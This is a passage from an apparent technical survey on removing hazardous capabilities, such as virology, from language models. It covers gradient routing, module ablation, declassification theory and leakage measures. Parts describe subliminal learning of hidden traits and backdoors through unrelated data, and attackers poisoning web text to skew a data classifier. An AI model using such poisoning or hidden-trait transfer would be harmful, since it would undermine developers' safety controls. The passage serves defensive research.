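SGTM removed slightly more biology than even the strict filter, although it trained on all the medical articles. θ_F presumably absorbed the biology in them. But it seems to have absorbed a good deal of medicine and chemistry too, beyond what the developer intended, since the penalty on those subjects is 38%, compared with 7% for the weak filter.

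Keeping forget data away from θ_R also made the full model bad at biology, because the small θ_F had to learn nearly everything specific to biology by itself. Before ablation, the default version of SGTM already had a biology penalty of 85%. That model would be of little use to a vetted laboratory, and it arguably fails the presence condition from the previous section.

Shilov and colleagues then tried a looser version. They enlarged θ_F from 64 to 256 neurons per layer and let biology articles update the embeddings and the MLP neurons' outgoing weights, all of which stay in the model after ablation. The biology penalty fell to 30% before ablation and was still 88% afterwards. General performance was 1% better than the unfiltered model's. Letting the forget data update retained parameters directly therefore made the full model far more useful but reduced removal by 11 points. The larger θ_F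 probably accounts for some of the gain in usefulness.

They repeated the main comparison with military history instead of biology and found the same pattern. Both experiments use small models and measure only loss, which may not directly reflect a model's ability to do anything dangerous.

### Modules that join in at random

Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method Roland and colleagues published in July 2026, gives each capability its own module. Every MLP layer has a large core and several small modules, and the layer's output is the sum of the active parts. θ_R consists of the core, the attention layers, the embeddings and everything else that the modules share.

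| Batch | Active | Updated |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | Core and virology module | Module always, core with probability p_as |
| General | Core, plus one random module with probability p_cr | Everything active |
| Unlabeled | Core and all modules | Everything |

When p_as is above zero, forget data updates θ_R directly by design. Roland and colleagues used 0.3 for children's stories and 0.5 for scientific papers, so about half of the virology batches trained the core. They accept this as a controlled exception that lets the core learn whatever virology papers share with other text.

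The second probability, p_cr, opens the same indirect route as SGTM's unlabeled batches. If p_cr is 0.2 and there are four modules, the virology module is active in 5% of the general batches and influences what the core learns from them. Roland and colleagues varied p_cr on the children's stories and measured compute ratios on general stories:

| p_cr | All modules off | One module on |
|---|---|---|
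| 0 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | About 0.93 | About 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.79 | Not given |

At 0, the core works best alone, and switching on a module for one topic makes the core worse at everything else. At 1, the core always trains with a module and comes to depend on having one, much as the retained weight did in the co-adaptation example. Moderate values somewhat reduce performance without modules but keep performance stable with them.

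Raising p_cr from 0 to 1 also lowered the compute ratio on the removed topics from 0.77 to 0.71, so removal improved slightly as interference from the modules increased. Some of that improvement is probably general damage, since the core also became worse at all stories.

GRAM had another leak that its designers didn't intend. Large models process a batch in several small pieces and add up the gradients before each update. If a virology piece and a general piece share one total, one piece's gradient reaches parameters it wasn't supposed to update. Roland and colleagues fixed this by detaching the parameters that a piece may not change, so those parameters still take part in the forward pass but collect no gradient from that piece.

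In a single test of a model with 200 million parameters, the fix raised the compute ratio on retained specialties from 0.75 to 1.11. Most of the harm apparently came from general text diluting the modules. Roland and colleagues call the opposite leak, from specialist text into the core, "largely benign". That leak is the one that matters for containment, but the ratio on removed subjects barely changed, from 0.70 to 0.69, so they seem to be right in this case.

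### GRAM's results

On children's stories, GRAM's compute ratio was 0.95 on topics whose module was active, compared with 0.96 for separately trained filtered models. On general stories, the figures were 0.94 and 0.96. In one test prompt, a boy called Samuel wakes to a strange whirring outside his home. The model wrote about a small glowing alien with the alien-story module on, and about tiny robots working in the fields with it off.

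Roland and colleagues then increased the number of removable topics from 4 to 20 while keeping the total amount of text on them the same. The ratio stayed around 0.88 on general stories and around 0.9 on active topics. On removed topics, it ranged from about 0.65 to 0.74 and rose modestly as topics were added, probably because each module had less text to learn from.

The realistic test used 16 billion tokens of web text, code and general scientific papers, plus 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The general papers went through the same processing as the specialist ones, so a model couldn't improve on virology just by learning how papers are formatted. Each module had 49 million parameters, and the main model had 800 million. GRAM matched the five filtered models using a fifth of their training compute.

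In the test with half of the labels missing, GRAM achieved better removal than filtering but slightly worse general performance, with a ratio of 0.96 against 0.99. To get good results here, Roland and colleagues had to shrink each module from 10% of the size of an ordinary MLP layer, as in the main test, to 1.25%. They attribute the better removal to absorption but did not investigate the mechanism directly.

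In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, ratios on removed specialties fell as the models grew, for both filtering and GRAM. In a small model, most of the improvement on virology papers comes from learning ordinary English, which the core learns anyway. A larger model learns more of what is specific to virology, so removing that knowledge makes a bigger difference.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use the method on a much larger model, but the evidence is weaker at the two largest sizes, where Roland and colleagues trained only one GRAM model each. The 5-billion-parameter model did suspiciously well on virology with its module on. They had introduced their fix for mixed gradients at that size but still trained the model on extra specialist text to compensate for that problem.

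### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

SGTM and GRAM have to be in place from the start of training. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, apply gradient masking to models that already have the hazardous knowledge. Their method, REX, published in October 2026, works on mixture-of-experts models:

1. Find the eight experts in each layer that hazardous text uses most, relative to general text.
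2. Copy them as new, removable experts and scale down the originals, to between 30% and 70% of their strength.
3. Train on both kinds of text. Hazardous text may update only the new experts and the router, and general text may update only the original experts and the router.
4. Delete the new experts.
5. Clean up the remaining experts with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes the model's activations on hazardous text toward a random direction.

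Attention layers and embeddings stay frozen in step 3, but the router learns from hazardous text, and most of the router remains after the deletion. The cleanup in step 5 violates noninterference much more, because it deliberately trains θ_R on hazardous text.

Jin and colleagues measured biology knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%:

| Model | Original | New experts deleted | Deleted, then cleaned up | Cleanup only |
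|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 62.9% | 32.4% | 41.6% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 64.3% | 29.6% | 33.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 70.2% | 33.6% | 48.5% |

The effect of the deletion is specific to the new experts. In Intern-S2, deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts lowered the score only from 79.4% to 78.9%. But all three models retained most of their biology knowledge after the new experts were deleted, and the cleanup accounts for most of the final drop.

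When Jin and colleagues put the new experts back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 model, its score rose from 32.4% to 80.8%. They conclude that the new experts store the knowledge. But the new experts could also be partly restoring access to knowledge in θ_R, by giving hazardous text a way around the experts that the cleanup disrupted. The model without the new experts scored 62.9% before the cleanup, so θ_R held a lot of biology knowledge at that point, and the cleanup changed only three of its 40 layers. Ordinary fine-tuning of the cleaned model, without the new experts, brought the score back to 63.0%, which also suggests that θ_R had kept the knowledge.

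The training settings give another reason to doubt exclusivity. In four of the six runs, including this one, the new experts were kept fixed at their copied values, so they learned nothing from hazardous text. The experts they were copied from are still in θ_R at reduced strength, changed only by training on general text and by the cleanup.

REX may still be useful for models that already exist, and it limited hazardous knowledge better than the cleanup alone did. But these models have no filtered counterpart to compare with, so nobody can check containment.

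### What strict noninterference would forbid

If every label is correct, a developer could make SGTM satisfy training noninterference exactly by treating all general text as labeled retain data, letting only that text update the embeddings and normalization layers, and giving θ_R its own optimizer, clipping and step counter. θ_R would then train just as it does in the filtered model. This is essentially the frozen-base design with the two stages interleaved, and it has a similar weakness, because θ_R is never trained to work with θ_F. GRAM's drop from 0.98 to 0.87 when a module is added to an unprepared core gives some idea of how much this weakness matters.

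With missing labels, the strict condition has a stranger consequence. Take the two-parameter network again, with one labeled forget example and one unlabeled copy of it:

| Training | Final r | Unaffected by the labeled example? |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that removes both | 0 | Yes |
| SGTM | 0.09 | No |
| Filter that misses the unlabeled copy | 0.10 | Yes |

A developer who could build the perfect filter would not need absorption. The realistic choice is between 0.09 and 0.10, and only the worse option meets the strict condition. Under that condition, labeled forget data cannot affect θ_R at all, even by protecting it from unlabeled forget data. If the condition also covers the unlabeled copy, both realistic options fail it, and SGTM comes closer to the target.

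The other forbidden flows should be treated differently. Letting modules join general batches mainly improves the full model, and direct updates to shared parameters help it learn the capability. These are reasons to allow some interference, but they concern general performance and whether the full model has the capability, rather than removal. REX's cleanup lowers the test score a great deal, but a criterion should still flag it because the cleanup may only be hiding knowledge that θ_R still has.

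A weaker condition would let forget data influence θ_R as long as nobody can get more of the capability from the ablated model than from the filtered one. Absorption could satisfy this condition. However, the training code alone can be enough to establish strict noninterference, while the weaker condition depends on what an attacker might do with the weights.

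## Declassification: which shared knowledge may remain

A model trained on a virology paper learns about cells, antibodies and statistics as well as viruses. Doctors and students need much of this knowledge, as does anyone planning a biological weapon. Strict noninterference prevents all of it from passing from the forget data into θ_R, so the public model can learn it only from the retain data. Roland and colleagues warn that if a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with useful ones, no method may be able to separate them cleanly. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of data filtering, aimed to greatly reduce a model's knowledge of topics that stand in for biological threats while keeping its general knowledge about the same.

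In security research, declassification is a deliberate exception to noninterference. Sabelfeld and Sands's *Declassification* (2009) gives several examples: a statistician publishes the average of a set of secret salaries, a seller reveals information after the buyer pays for it, and a login program reveals whether a password guess was right. None of these systems could work under strict noninterference. It is difficult to permit the intended release without also permitting others.

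### Specifying what may pass

One way to describe a permitted release is to group together the possible secrets that the observer can't tell apart. If the secret is an integer and the observer may learn nothing about it, all integers are in one group. If the observer may learn only whether the integer is even or odd, there are two groups, the even integers and the odd integers. Such a grouping defines an equivalence relation.

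Let s(m) be what the observer sees when the secret is m. A program releases no more than parity if, for all integers m and n,

m mod 2 = n mod 2 implies s(m) = s(n)

For example, 4 and 10 are both even, so the observer must see the same thing for both. A program that prints the remainder after division by 2 passes because it prints 0 for both numbers, but one that prints the remainder after division by 4 fails because it prints 0 for 4 and 2 for 10. The condition only limits what a program may reveal, so a program that prints nothing also passes. If all integers are in one group, the condition becomes ordinary noninterference.

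Delimited release, which Sabelfeld and Myers proposed, lets a programmer define the groups by listing expressions called escape hatches. If E is the list, a program P satisfies delimited release when, for all starting states s and t,

s =_L t and e(s) = e(t) for every e in E together imply P(s) =_L P(t)

Suppose the only escape hatch is the average of two salaries. Salaries of 30 and 50 have the same average as salaries of 20 and 60, so the program must produce the same low output for both pairs. A program that publishes the average outputs 40 for both and satisfies the condition. But a program could first overwrite the second salary with the first and then publish the average, which would be 30 for one pair and 20 for the other. This program fails because the condition uses the values the escape hatches have before the program runs.

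Nobody appears to have applied delimited release to capability containment, but it translates easily. Let E(D_F) be the permitted content of the forget data. Then for any two forget sets and every seed,

E(D_F) = E(D_F′) implies T_R(D_R, D_F, ω) = T_R(D_R, D_F′, ω)

In other words, if two forget sets agree on the permitted content, training must produce the same retained parameters.

Suppose a developer permits textbook facts but forbids laboratory protocols. One training method raises a retained weight r by 0.1 for each textbook fact and ignores protocol steps. A second method raises r by 0.05 for each item in the forget data. Sets A and B contain the same four facts, and C contains only two of them.

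| Forget set | Textbook facts | Protocol steps | r, learning from facts only | r, learning from everything at half strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A and B have the same permitted content, so r must be the same for both. The facts-only method meets this requirement, but the half-strength method doesn't. C has different permitted content, so its r may differ.

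Permitting some content also changes which model the ablated model must match. The new reference model is trained by the same procedure, but its forget set contains only the permitted facts. The absence condition then applies to this reference model, which must still lack the dangerous capability even though it knows more than the original filtered model.

The simplest way to comply is to move the permitted sentences into the retain data and apply strict noninterference to the rest, but a developer has to find those sentences first. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites earlier findings that unwanted tokens often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents discards good text. Labeling whole documents has the same problem, because one label can't separate a textbook fact from a protocol step in the same paper.

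Developers also need to choose E carefully, because delimited release ignores how hard it is to compute a secret from the permitted content. Suppose E includes a copy of each protocol encrypted with a fixed key. Two forget sets with different protocols then have different permitted content, so the condition lets θ_R learn the protocols themselves. Sabelfeld and Sands describe the same flaw in programs that may release a secret only in encrypted or hashed form.

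### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands classify release policies by what they release, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when. Each question suggests a rule for networks:

| Question | Rule in ordinary software | Possible rule for a network |
|---|---|---|
| What? | Release only four digits of a card number | Textbook facts may reach θ_R, but protocol steps may not |
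| Who? | Only the owner of the data may release it | Only vetted laboratories may use the module, and only the developer may set the labels |
| Where? | Release happens only at one marked line of code | Forget data may update the embeddings but no other retained parameters |
| When? | Release happens only after payment | Details of a software flaw may reach θ_R once the vendor has fixed it |

A rule about one of these does not restrict the others. For instance, the looser version of SGTM restricted where in θ_R biology articles could cause updates, but not which biology knowledge those updates could add. Intransitive noninterference also restricts where information passes, by requiring all of it to go through a trusted component. That component can inspect a message before releasing it, whereas SGTM has no component that checks which facts a gradient carries.

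GRAM's p_as, the probability that a virology batch also updates the core, is a release rate. Sabelfeld and Sands classify infrequent release as a policy about when information is released. Similarly, p_as determines how often information passes to the core, but not which information.

The rate limits each fact less than one might expect. If k separate virology batches contain a fact, the probability that at least one of them updates the core is

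1 − (1 − p_as)^k

With p_as at 0.5, this probability is 50% for one batch, 87.5% for three and 99.9% for ten. With p_as at 0.3, it is still 97% for ten batches. One update may teach the core very little, but the formula is the same for a textbook fact and a protocol step. Facts that appear in many papers get more updates than rare ones, which helps only if the dangerous facts are rare.

According to Roland and colleagues, raising the setting makes the full model more competent at the capability but makes the modules less separate. Choosing a value by weighing these effects is reasonable engineering, but it doesn't decide which virology knowledge the public should have.

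### Testing the release rules

Sabelfeld and Sands propose four principles for checking any definition of declassification. They treat a definition's failure to satisfy a principle as a sign of possible weakness, but don't consider the principles mandatory.

Semantic consistency requires that replacing part of a program with an equivalent part never change the verdict, provided neither part declassifies anything. Rules about source code often fail this test. Suppose a training script adds a forget example's gradient to a retained weight and immediately subtracts it again. A rule that forbids forget gradients from modifying θ_R would reject this script but accept an equivalent one without those two lines. The condition based on E gives both scripts the same verdict because it depends only on the parameters that training produces.

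Criteria based on where parameters are located can fail too. Swapping a hidden unit in θ_F with one in θ_R leaves the network's function unchanged, but ablation then deletes the wrong unit. Even after a swap within θ_R, the weights no longer exactly match the reference model's.

The verdict depends on what "equivalent" means, which Sabelfeld and Sands tie to what the attacker can observe. An attacker who has the weights can undo a swap within θ_R, so ignoring such swaps is reasonable. The same attacker can distinguish the switch network, whose θ_R holds a hidden table, from a network without such a table, so those two shouldn't count as equivalent. A location criterion can therefore pass if it ignores harmless rearrangements within θ_R and if the labels θ_F and θ_R move with their units.

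Conservativity requires that a policy with no exceptions be the same as noninterference. The rule based on E meets this requirement, because if E permits nothing, all forget sets agree on the permitted content. Setting p_as to 0 isn't enough for noninterference, because if p_cr is above 0, the virology module still affects what the core learns from general text.

Monotonicity of release means that adding a permitted release can't make a secure program insecure. The rule based on E satisfies this principle, since permitting more facts leaves fewer pairs of forget sets that must give the same θ_R. Containment as a whole doesn't satisfy it. Suppose a dangerous task requires three facts and the developer has permitted two. Permitting the third could give the reference model the capability and violate the absence condition. Containment should fail monotonicity here, because a developer can be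 wrong about what is safe to permit.

Non-occlusion requires that a permitted release not hide a different leak. Delimited release fails this test, as a short program shows:

if true then low := high × high else low := declassify(high × high)

The second branch never runs, but its declassify statement makes the square of `high` an escape hatch for the whole program, so the leak in the first branch passes. A developer can avoid this in training by writing the list of permitted content separately instead of inferring it from every exception in the training code.

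Occlusion is a practical problem for GRAM. Before Roland and colleagues fixed the mixed-gradient problem, virology could enter the core by accident as well as by design through p_as, and a developer could not have told from its presence there alone which route it had taken. With an explicit E, a developer could train on two forget sets that differ only in protocol steps, and any difference in θ_R would be a violation.

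### When permitted facts add up

Sabelfeld and Sands describe a shop that may log up to four digits of a customer's card number for each purchase. If an attacker can choose which four, they can get all 16 digits from four purchases, even though each release follows the policy. The attacker can then distinguish any two cards, including two with the same first four digits, which look identical to someone who sees only those digits.

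A developer who publishes four successive models could reveal a whole protocol by permitting a different part of it in each. E must therefore cover everything the developer has released so far. If the permitted content together determines the forbidden content, any two forget sets that agree on the permitted part also agree on the forbidden part, so the condition does not protect the forbidden part.

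The pieces may also be scattered through harmless retain data, and a model can put them together without being asked to. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this by replacing the names of five cities with codes such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on each city's distances and directions from known places at least 2,000 km away, using 5,045 training examples per city, none of which named it. They then asked the model what City 50337 was, with no training examples in the prompt and no written reasoning before the answer.

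Averaged over ten fine-tuned models, the answer was correct 56% of the time. The models also gave a 57% probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighboring countries. Similar results in other tasks make it unlikely that this depends on geography:

- **Coins:** The training data were individual coin flips. Based on the probabilities the models gave, the researchers could tell whether a model had trained on a coin that landed heads 70% or 80% of the time in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5, and in all eight for GPT-4.
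- **Functions:** The training data were inputs and outputs of 19 unnamed functions, such as x + 14. GPT-3.5 could write definitions for most of the simple ones but had trouble with more complex ones.
- **Hidden bits:** The training data showed only whether sums of several unknown bits were odd or even. GPT-3.5 gave the correct bit values an average probability of 80%.

Treutlein and colleagues stress that the ability was unreliable, and they thought models of the time were unlikely to show it in dangerous subjects, where the inferences would be much more complex. They also trained on data built for each task, whereas clues in ordinary training data are mixed with much irrelevant text. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they compared, and both models are now old, so it would be risky to assume that current models can't do this.

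In the city experiment, the forget data would be any documents that reveal the city's name, and the retain data would be the distances. Deleting the forget data satisfies both strict noninterference and delimited release, but the filtered model still works out the name from the distances. Siddiqui and colleagues list models' ability to rederive harmful information from benign data as one of the limits of filtering.

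*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes the point using mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If the harmful and safe data are independent samples, a model trained only on the safe data has zero mutual information with the harmful sample. But the safe data may still help with the harmful task, so a developer has to test the reference model and, if it has the capability, move more of the clues into the forget data.

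### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Treutlein and colleagues' distances at least had an obvious connection to the hidden city. In 2025, Alex Cloud, who had led the original work on gradient routing, and others reported that a model can pick up a trait from data with no visible connection to it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

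1. Instruct a "teacher" model to love cats.
2. Have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard any answer that contains anything besides numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a "student", usually a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining answers without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student to name its favorite animal.

The student sometimes outputs "cats". According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), the filter in the original experiments removed 23% to 38% of the number data, so the remaining text had passed a strict check.

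A small example suggests how this can happen. Suppose a model's score for "cat" is 2w and its score for the number 087 is 3w, where w is a shared weight. In the teacher, w is 1, so the scores are 2 and 3. In the student, w starts at 0. The student is trained to match the teacher's score for 087, with a loss of half the squared error and a learning rate of 0.1. One step moves the student's w to 0.9, which raises its score for "cat" from 0 to 1.8 although no cat appeared in the data. If the student's two scores depended on different weights, learning the number would not affect its score for "cat".

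Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and several animals, using 10,000 training examples each time. They trained low-rank adapters (LoRA) of various ranks. The share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from a baseline of 8.9% to 50.4% at the best rank with Qwen's standard system prompt, and to 97.9% with a ChatGPT prompt in both training and testing. The effect almost disappeared when they trained with the standard prompt and tested without it. It also depended on the rank, and at rank 512 the share with the standard prompt was 10.3%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. They concluded that it was an artifact of LoRA.

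That conclusion now looks too broad. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect in a 160-million-parameter model, Pythia, even when they trained all its weights. They also tested whether teacher and student need to be copies of the same model. For each kind of pair, they counted the students that favored the teacher's animal more than every comparison student trained on numbers from an unbiased model:

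| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median increase among those, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Sharing a model isn't strictly necessary, but it makes the effect much stronger.

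Researchers disagree about what carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced every number with a random draw that matched only the teacher's number frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. A developer can't rely on shuffling to remove the signal if frequencies alone can carry it.

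Most of these experiments involve preferences, which are much simpler than knowledge of virology. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that backdoors and some capabilities can also pass this way, but its example capability is predicting the outputs of a small random network. This is weak evidence that a student could learn a laboratory protocol from lists of numbers.

Subliminal learning still matters for the definition because developers often train models on text that other models wrote. Suppose a model trained on virology data writes arithmetic exercises, and the developer labels them as retain data. If the retain set D_R is fixed, the full and filtered runs use the same exercises, so strict noninterference holds and any hidden trait appears in both models. If the training procedure T includes writing the exercises, changing the forget data can change the exercises and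 therefore θ_R. The developer should include writing the exercises in T, because treating them as fixed labels them low even though a model trained on high data wrote them.

This history could be long. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, each model in a chain was trained on the previous model's outputs. When a trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly over later generations.

### When an attacker can influence the release

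Developers train on text from the web, so an attacker can write some of it. The attacker might publish pages that lead a classifier to label protocols as textbook biology. The developer's policy would be unchanged, but the attacker would influence what it allows through.

Robust declassification addresses this risk. As Sabelfeld and Sands explain, it requires that an active attacker learn no more about secrets than one who only watches. For training, this means comparing four runs, one for each combination of two forget sets and two versions of the attacker's pages, harmless and malicious. If both forget sets give the same θ_R with the harmless pages, they must also give the same θ_R as each other with the malicious pages.

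The requirement doesn't limit what a developer releases without the attacker's help. A developer could satisfy it by always putting every protocol in the retain data, so it can only supplement a rule about permitted content.

*The Duality of Information Flow* (Gouni, Pfenning and Aldrich, July 2026) shows how to express robust declassification within ordinary noninterference, even though allowing some secrets out seems to require weakening it. The paper's programming language has two kinds of label. A dependency label records which data a result depends on, and an anti-dependency label states which data must not influence a computation that uses the result.

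Their example is a password checker, whose answer depends on the secret password and so would normally carry a "secret" label. A declassification function removes that label and adds an anti-dependency on untrusted data. If a computation with untrusted input then uses the answer, the type system records the conflict. The language guarantees that the answer can't affect any part of the program whose type shows no conflict, just as if it had never been declassified.

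Earlier definitions of robust declassification compare four runs of a program. Gouni and colleagues need to compare only two, as in ordinary noninterference, because the types specify which results need protection from which inputs. They checked their proofs with Lean, a proof assistant. A developer who only observes the results of training has no such types and would still need to compare four runs.

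Login programs have to accept guesses from untrusted users, so the restriction can't stay in place forever. Earlier systems let a programmer endorse a guess (mark it as trusted) and then release the answer. Gouni and colleagues object that endorsement doesn't stop anyone from trying every password. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possibilities. In their version, a separate function limits how often users can guess, and only that function may remove the restriction.

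The same objection applies to vetting training data by source. Approving a journal as trustworthy doesn't show that everything in its articles may reach θ_R. A training script could carry labels from documents to gradients, but a gradient from a mixed document would inherit the labels of every sentence in it. The developer would still need a trusted step to decide which sentences may pass.

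## Quantified leakage: how much of the capability remains

Noninterference either holds or fails, so it can't rank two methods that both let some forget data influence θ_R, such as SGTM and an imperfect filter. A developer choosing between them needs to know how much influence each one allows. Security researchers have several measures of this, which can give very different values for the same leak.

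### Channels and Shannon leakage

A channel is a table that describes how a secret affects what an observer sees. It has a row for each possible secret x and a column for each possible observation y. The entry C(x, y) is the probability of seeing y when the secret is x, so every row adds up to 1. This is the channel for the one-bit encryption example, with a key that is 0 with a probability of 99%:

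| Message | Observer sees 0 | Observer sees 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The observer starts with a prior, which gives each secret a probability. If both messages are equally likely at first, an observer who sees a 1 can be 99% sure the message is 1. Leakage measures how much more the observer knows about the secret after the observation than before it.

The oldest measure uses Shannon entropy:

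H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A secret's entropy is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify it, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 32 bits for a random 32-bit number. Shannon leakage, also called mutual information, is the average fall in entropy after the observation. In the encryption example, entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.08, so the channel leaks 0.92 bits. A program that reveals the last five bits of a random 32-bit number leaks 5 bits and leaves 27 bits of entropy.

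### Two programs that leak eight or nine bits

Shannon leakage is a poor guide to whether an attacker can guess the secret. Aarhus University's lecture slides *Quantitative security* (2025) reproduce a 2009 argument by the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith that uses two short programs. In both, the secret is equally likely to be any 64-bit number. The all-or-nothing program outputs the whole secret if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise outputs 1. The nine-bit program always outputs the secret's last nine bits.

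Neither program is random, so the Shannon leakage equals the entropy of the output. The all-or-nothing program outputs 1 with a probability of 7/8, and each multiple of 8 with a probability of 2⁻⁶⁴. Its leakage is therefore

(7/8) × log₂(8/7) + (1/8) × 64 ≈ 8.17 bits

| | All-or-nothing program | Nine-bit program |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon leakage | 8.17 bits | 9 bits |
| Shannon entropy left | 55.83 bits | 55 bits |
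| Chance of guessing the secret in one try | About 1/8 | 2⁻⁵⁵, or 1 in 36 quadrillion |
| Min-entropy leakage | About 61 bits | 9 bits |

The nine-bit program is slightly worse by Shannon's measure, even though its secret remains practically impossible to guess. The average number of guesses is no more useful as a measure. The attacker needs about 7 × 10¹⁸ guesses on average after the all-or-nothing program runs, because the output reveals almost nothing seven times out of eight.

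Smith's solution was to define leakage by the attack itself. The vulnerability of a secret is the attacker's chance of guessing it in one try, which is the largest probability in the prior. After an observation, the average chance becomes

V(X | Y) = Σ_y max_x p(x) C(x, y)

A secret's vulnerability is an attacker's chance of guessing it in one try. Min-entropy leakage is log₂ of the ratio of the vulnerability after the attacker sees the program's output to the vulnerability before. For the all-or-nothing program, the vulnerability rises from 2⁻⁶⁴ to about 2⁻³, so the leakage is about 61 bits. An attacker with m guesses succeeds with a probability of at most m times the vulnerability, so the measure is still useful when more than one guess is allowed.

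If a program is deterministic and every secret is equally likely, min-entropy leakage is log₂ of the number of different outputs. For example, if p is 1 and the secret s is a whole number from 0 to 7, the clinic's network that computed ReLU(2p + 0.001s) produces eight different scores, from 2.000 to 2.007. It therefore leaks all 3 bits of s, although s hardly changes the score. Rounding the score to one decimal place reduces the leakage to zero. Measuring leakage is thus a counting problem, and Wurm mentions approximate counting as an alternative to checking only whether a network satisfies noninterference.

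### Attackers with different aims

Min-entropy leakage assumes an attacker who gets one guess and needs the exact secret. A truncating program, which reveals everything except the last three bits of a 64-bit secret, leaks 61 bits by this measure, almost exactly the same as the all-or-nothing program. But the two programs help different attackers:

| Attacker's situation | All-or-nothing program | Truncating program |
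|---|---|---|
| One guess | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Eight guesses | 1/8 | 1 |
| One optional guess, scoring +1 if right and −1 if wrong | 1/8 | 0 |

The first two rows give the approximate chance of success, and the last gives the expected score. With the truncating program, an optional guess would be wrong seven times out of eight, so the attacker does better by not guessing.

A more general measure lets the analyst choose what the attacker wants. In this framework, which Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2019), in *An axiomatization of information flow measures*, analyze, a gain function g(w, x) gives the attacker's benefit from action w when the secret is x. Before seeing anything, the attacker picks the action with the highest expected gain:

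V_g = max_w Σ_x p(x) g(w, x)

After each observation, the attacker can pick again using the new probabilities. g-leakage compares the average gain after the observation with the gain before it, by subtracting or dividing. If g is 1 for an exact guess and 0 for anything else, the logarithm of the ratio is min-entropy leakage.

Alvim and colleagues prove that any measure of vulnerability can be written with a gain function if it is continuous and convex in the prior. Continuity means that a tiny change in the prior never makes vulnerability jump. If vulnerability after an observation is defined as an average over the possible observations, convexity is equivalent to requiring that observing never leaves the attacker worse off on average.

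They also prove that further processing of an observation can't increase leakage (a data-processing inequality). A model's answers are computed from its weights, so they can't reveal more about the forget data than the weights do. The same is true of a model that an attacker retrains from those weights, provided the attacker's own data are independent of the secret.

### Capacity and noninterference

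Leakage depends on the attacker's prior, so zero leakage for one prior doesn't guarantee safety. Suppose an attacker is 90% sure that a secret bit is 0, and then sees a signal that is right 80% of the time. Even if the signal is 1, the attacker's best guess is still 0, so the chance of guessing right stays at 90% and min-entropy leakage is zero. But the same signal would help an attacker who initially considered 0 and 1 equally likely.

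Capacity removes this dependence by taking the largest leakage over all priors. For min-entropy leakage, it is the logarithm of the sum of the largest entries in each column:

Capacity = log₂ Σ_y max_x C(x, y)

For the encryption channel, this is log₂(0.99 + 0.99), or about 0.99 bits. *Beyond Epsilon* (2026) uses the fact that min-entropy leakage reaches this value when every secret is equally likely.

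Capacity is zero exactly when noninterference holds. Each row sums to 1, so the column maximums sum to at least 1. Their sum is exactly 1, and the capacity zero, only when all the rows are identical. Identical rows mean that the secret has no effect on the probability of any observation, which is the definition of probabilistic noninterference. Shannon capacity is zero in the same cases, because mutual information is zero only when the secret and the observation are independent.

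For a trained network, each row could be a possible forget set and each column a possible θ_R. Zero capacity then means that θ_R has the same distribution whatever the forget data are. This is the version of training noninterference that assumes the attacker doesn't know the seed.

Capacity also limits g-leakage for every non-negative gain function. In the sum for the attacker's expected gain after an observation, replacing each C(x, y) with the largest entry in its column never lowers the total. The new total is the gain before the observation multiplied by the sum of the column maximums. With a capacity of 3 bits, an attacker's expected gain, averaged over possible observations, can therefore grow by a factor of at most 8 for any such gain function.

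The approximate guarantees from certified unlearning imply such a limit. If δ is 0 and every forget set gives θ_R a distribution within a factor of e^ε of the filtered model's, the column maximums add up to at most e^ε, so the capacity is at most 1.44ε bits. With ε = 0.5, this is 0.72 bits, and an attacker's expected gain rises by at most 65%.

Low capacity is good evidence of containment, but high capacity isn't necessarily evidence of danger, because capacity includes harmless information too. If a forget set could contain any number of documents up to about a million, and θ_R revealed only that number, the capacity would be 20 bits. Twenty bits would also be enough to identify the working version of a protocol among a million candidates.

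### What an average loss can hide

Researchers usually test containment by measuring the average loss on forget data. Cross-entropy loss is an average of −ln p, so it is closely related to Shannon entropy and has a similar weakness.

Suppose each question on a virology test has 1,024 possible answers. One ablated model gives the right answer a probability of almost 1 on an eighth of the questions and 1/1,024 on the rest, so its average loss is (7/8) × 6.93, or about 6.07. Another model gives the right answer a probability of 1/256 on every question, for an average loss of 5.55. The first model looks safer by average loss, even though it almost always answers an eighth of the questions correctly and the second model is right only 0.4% of the time.

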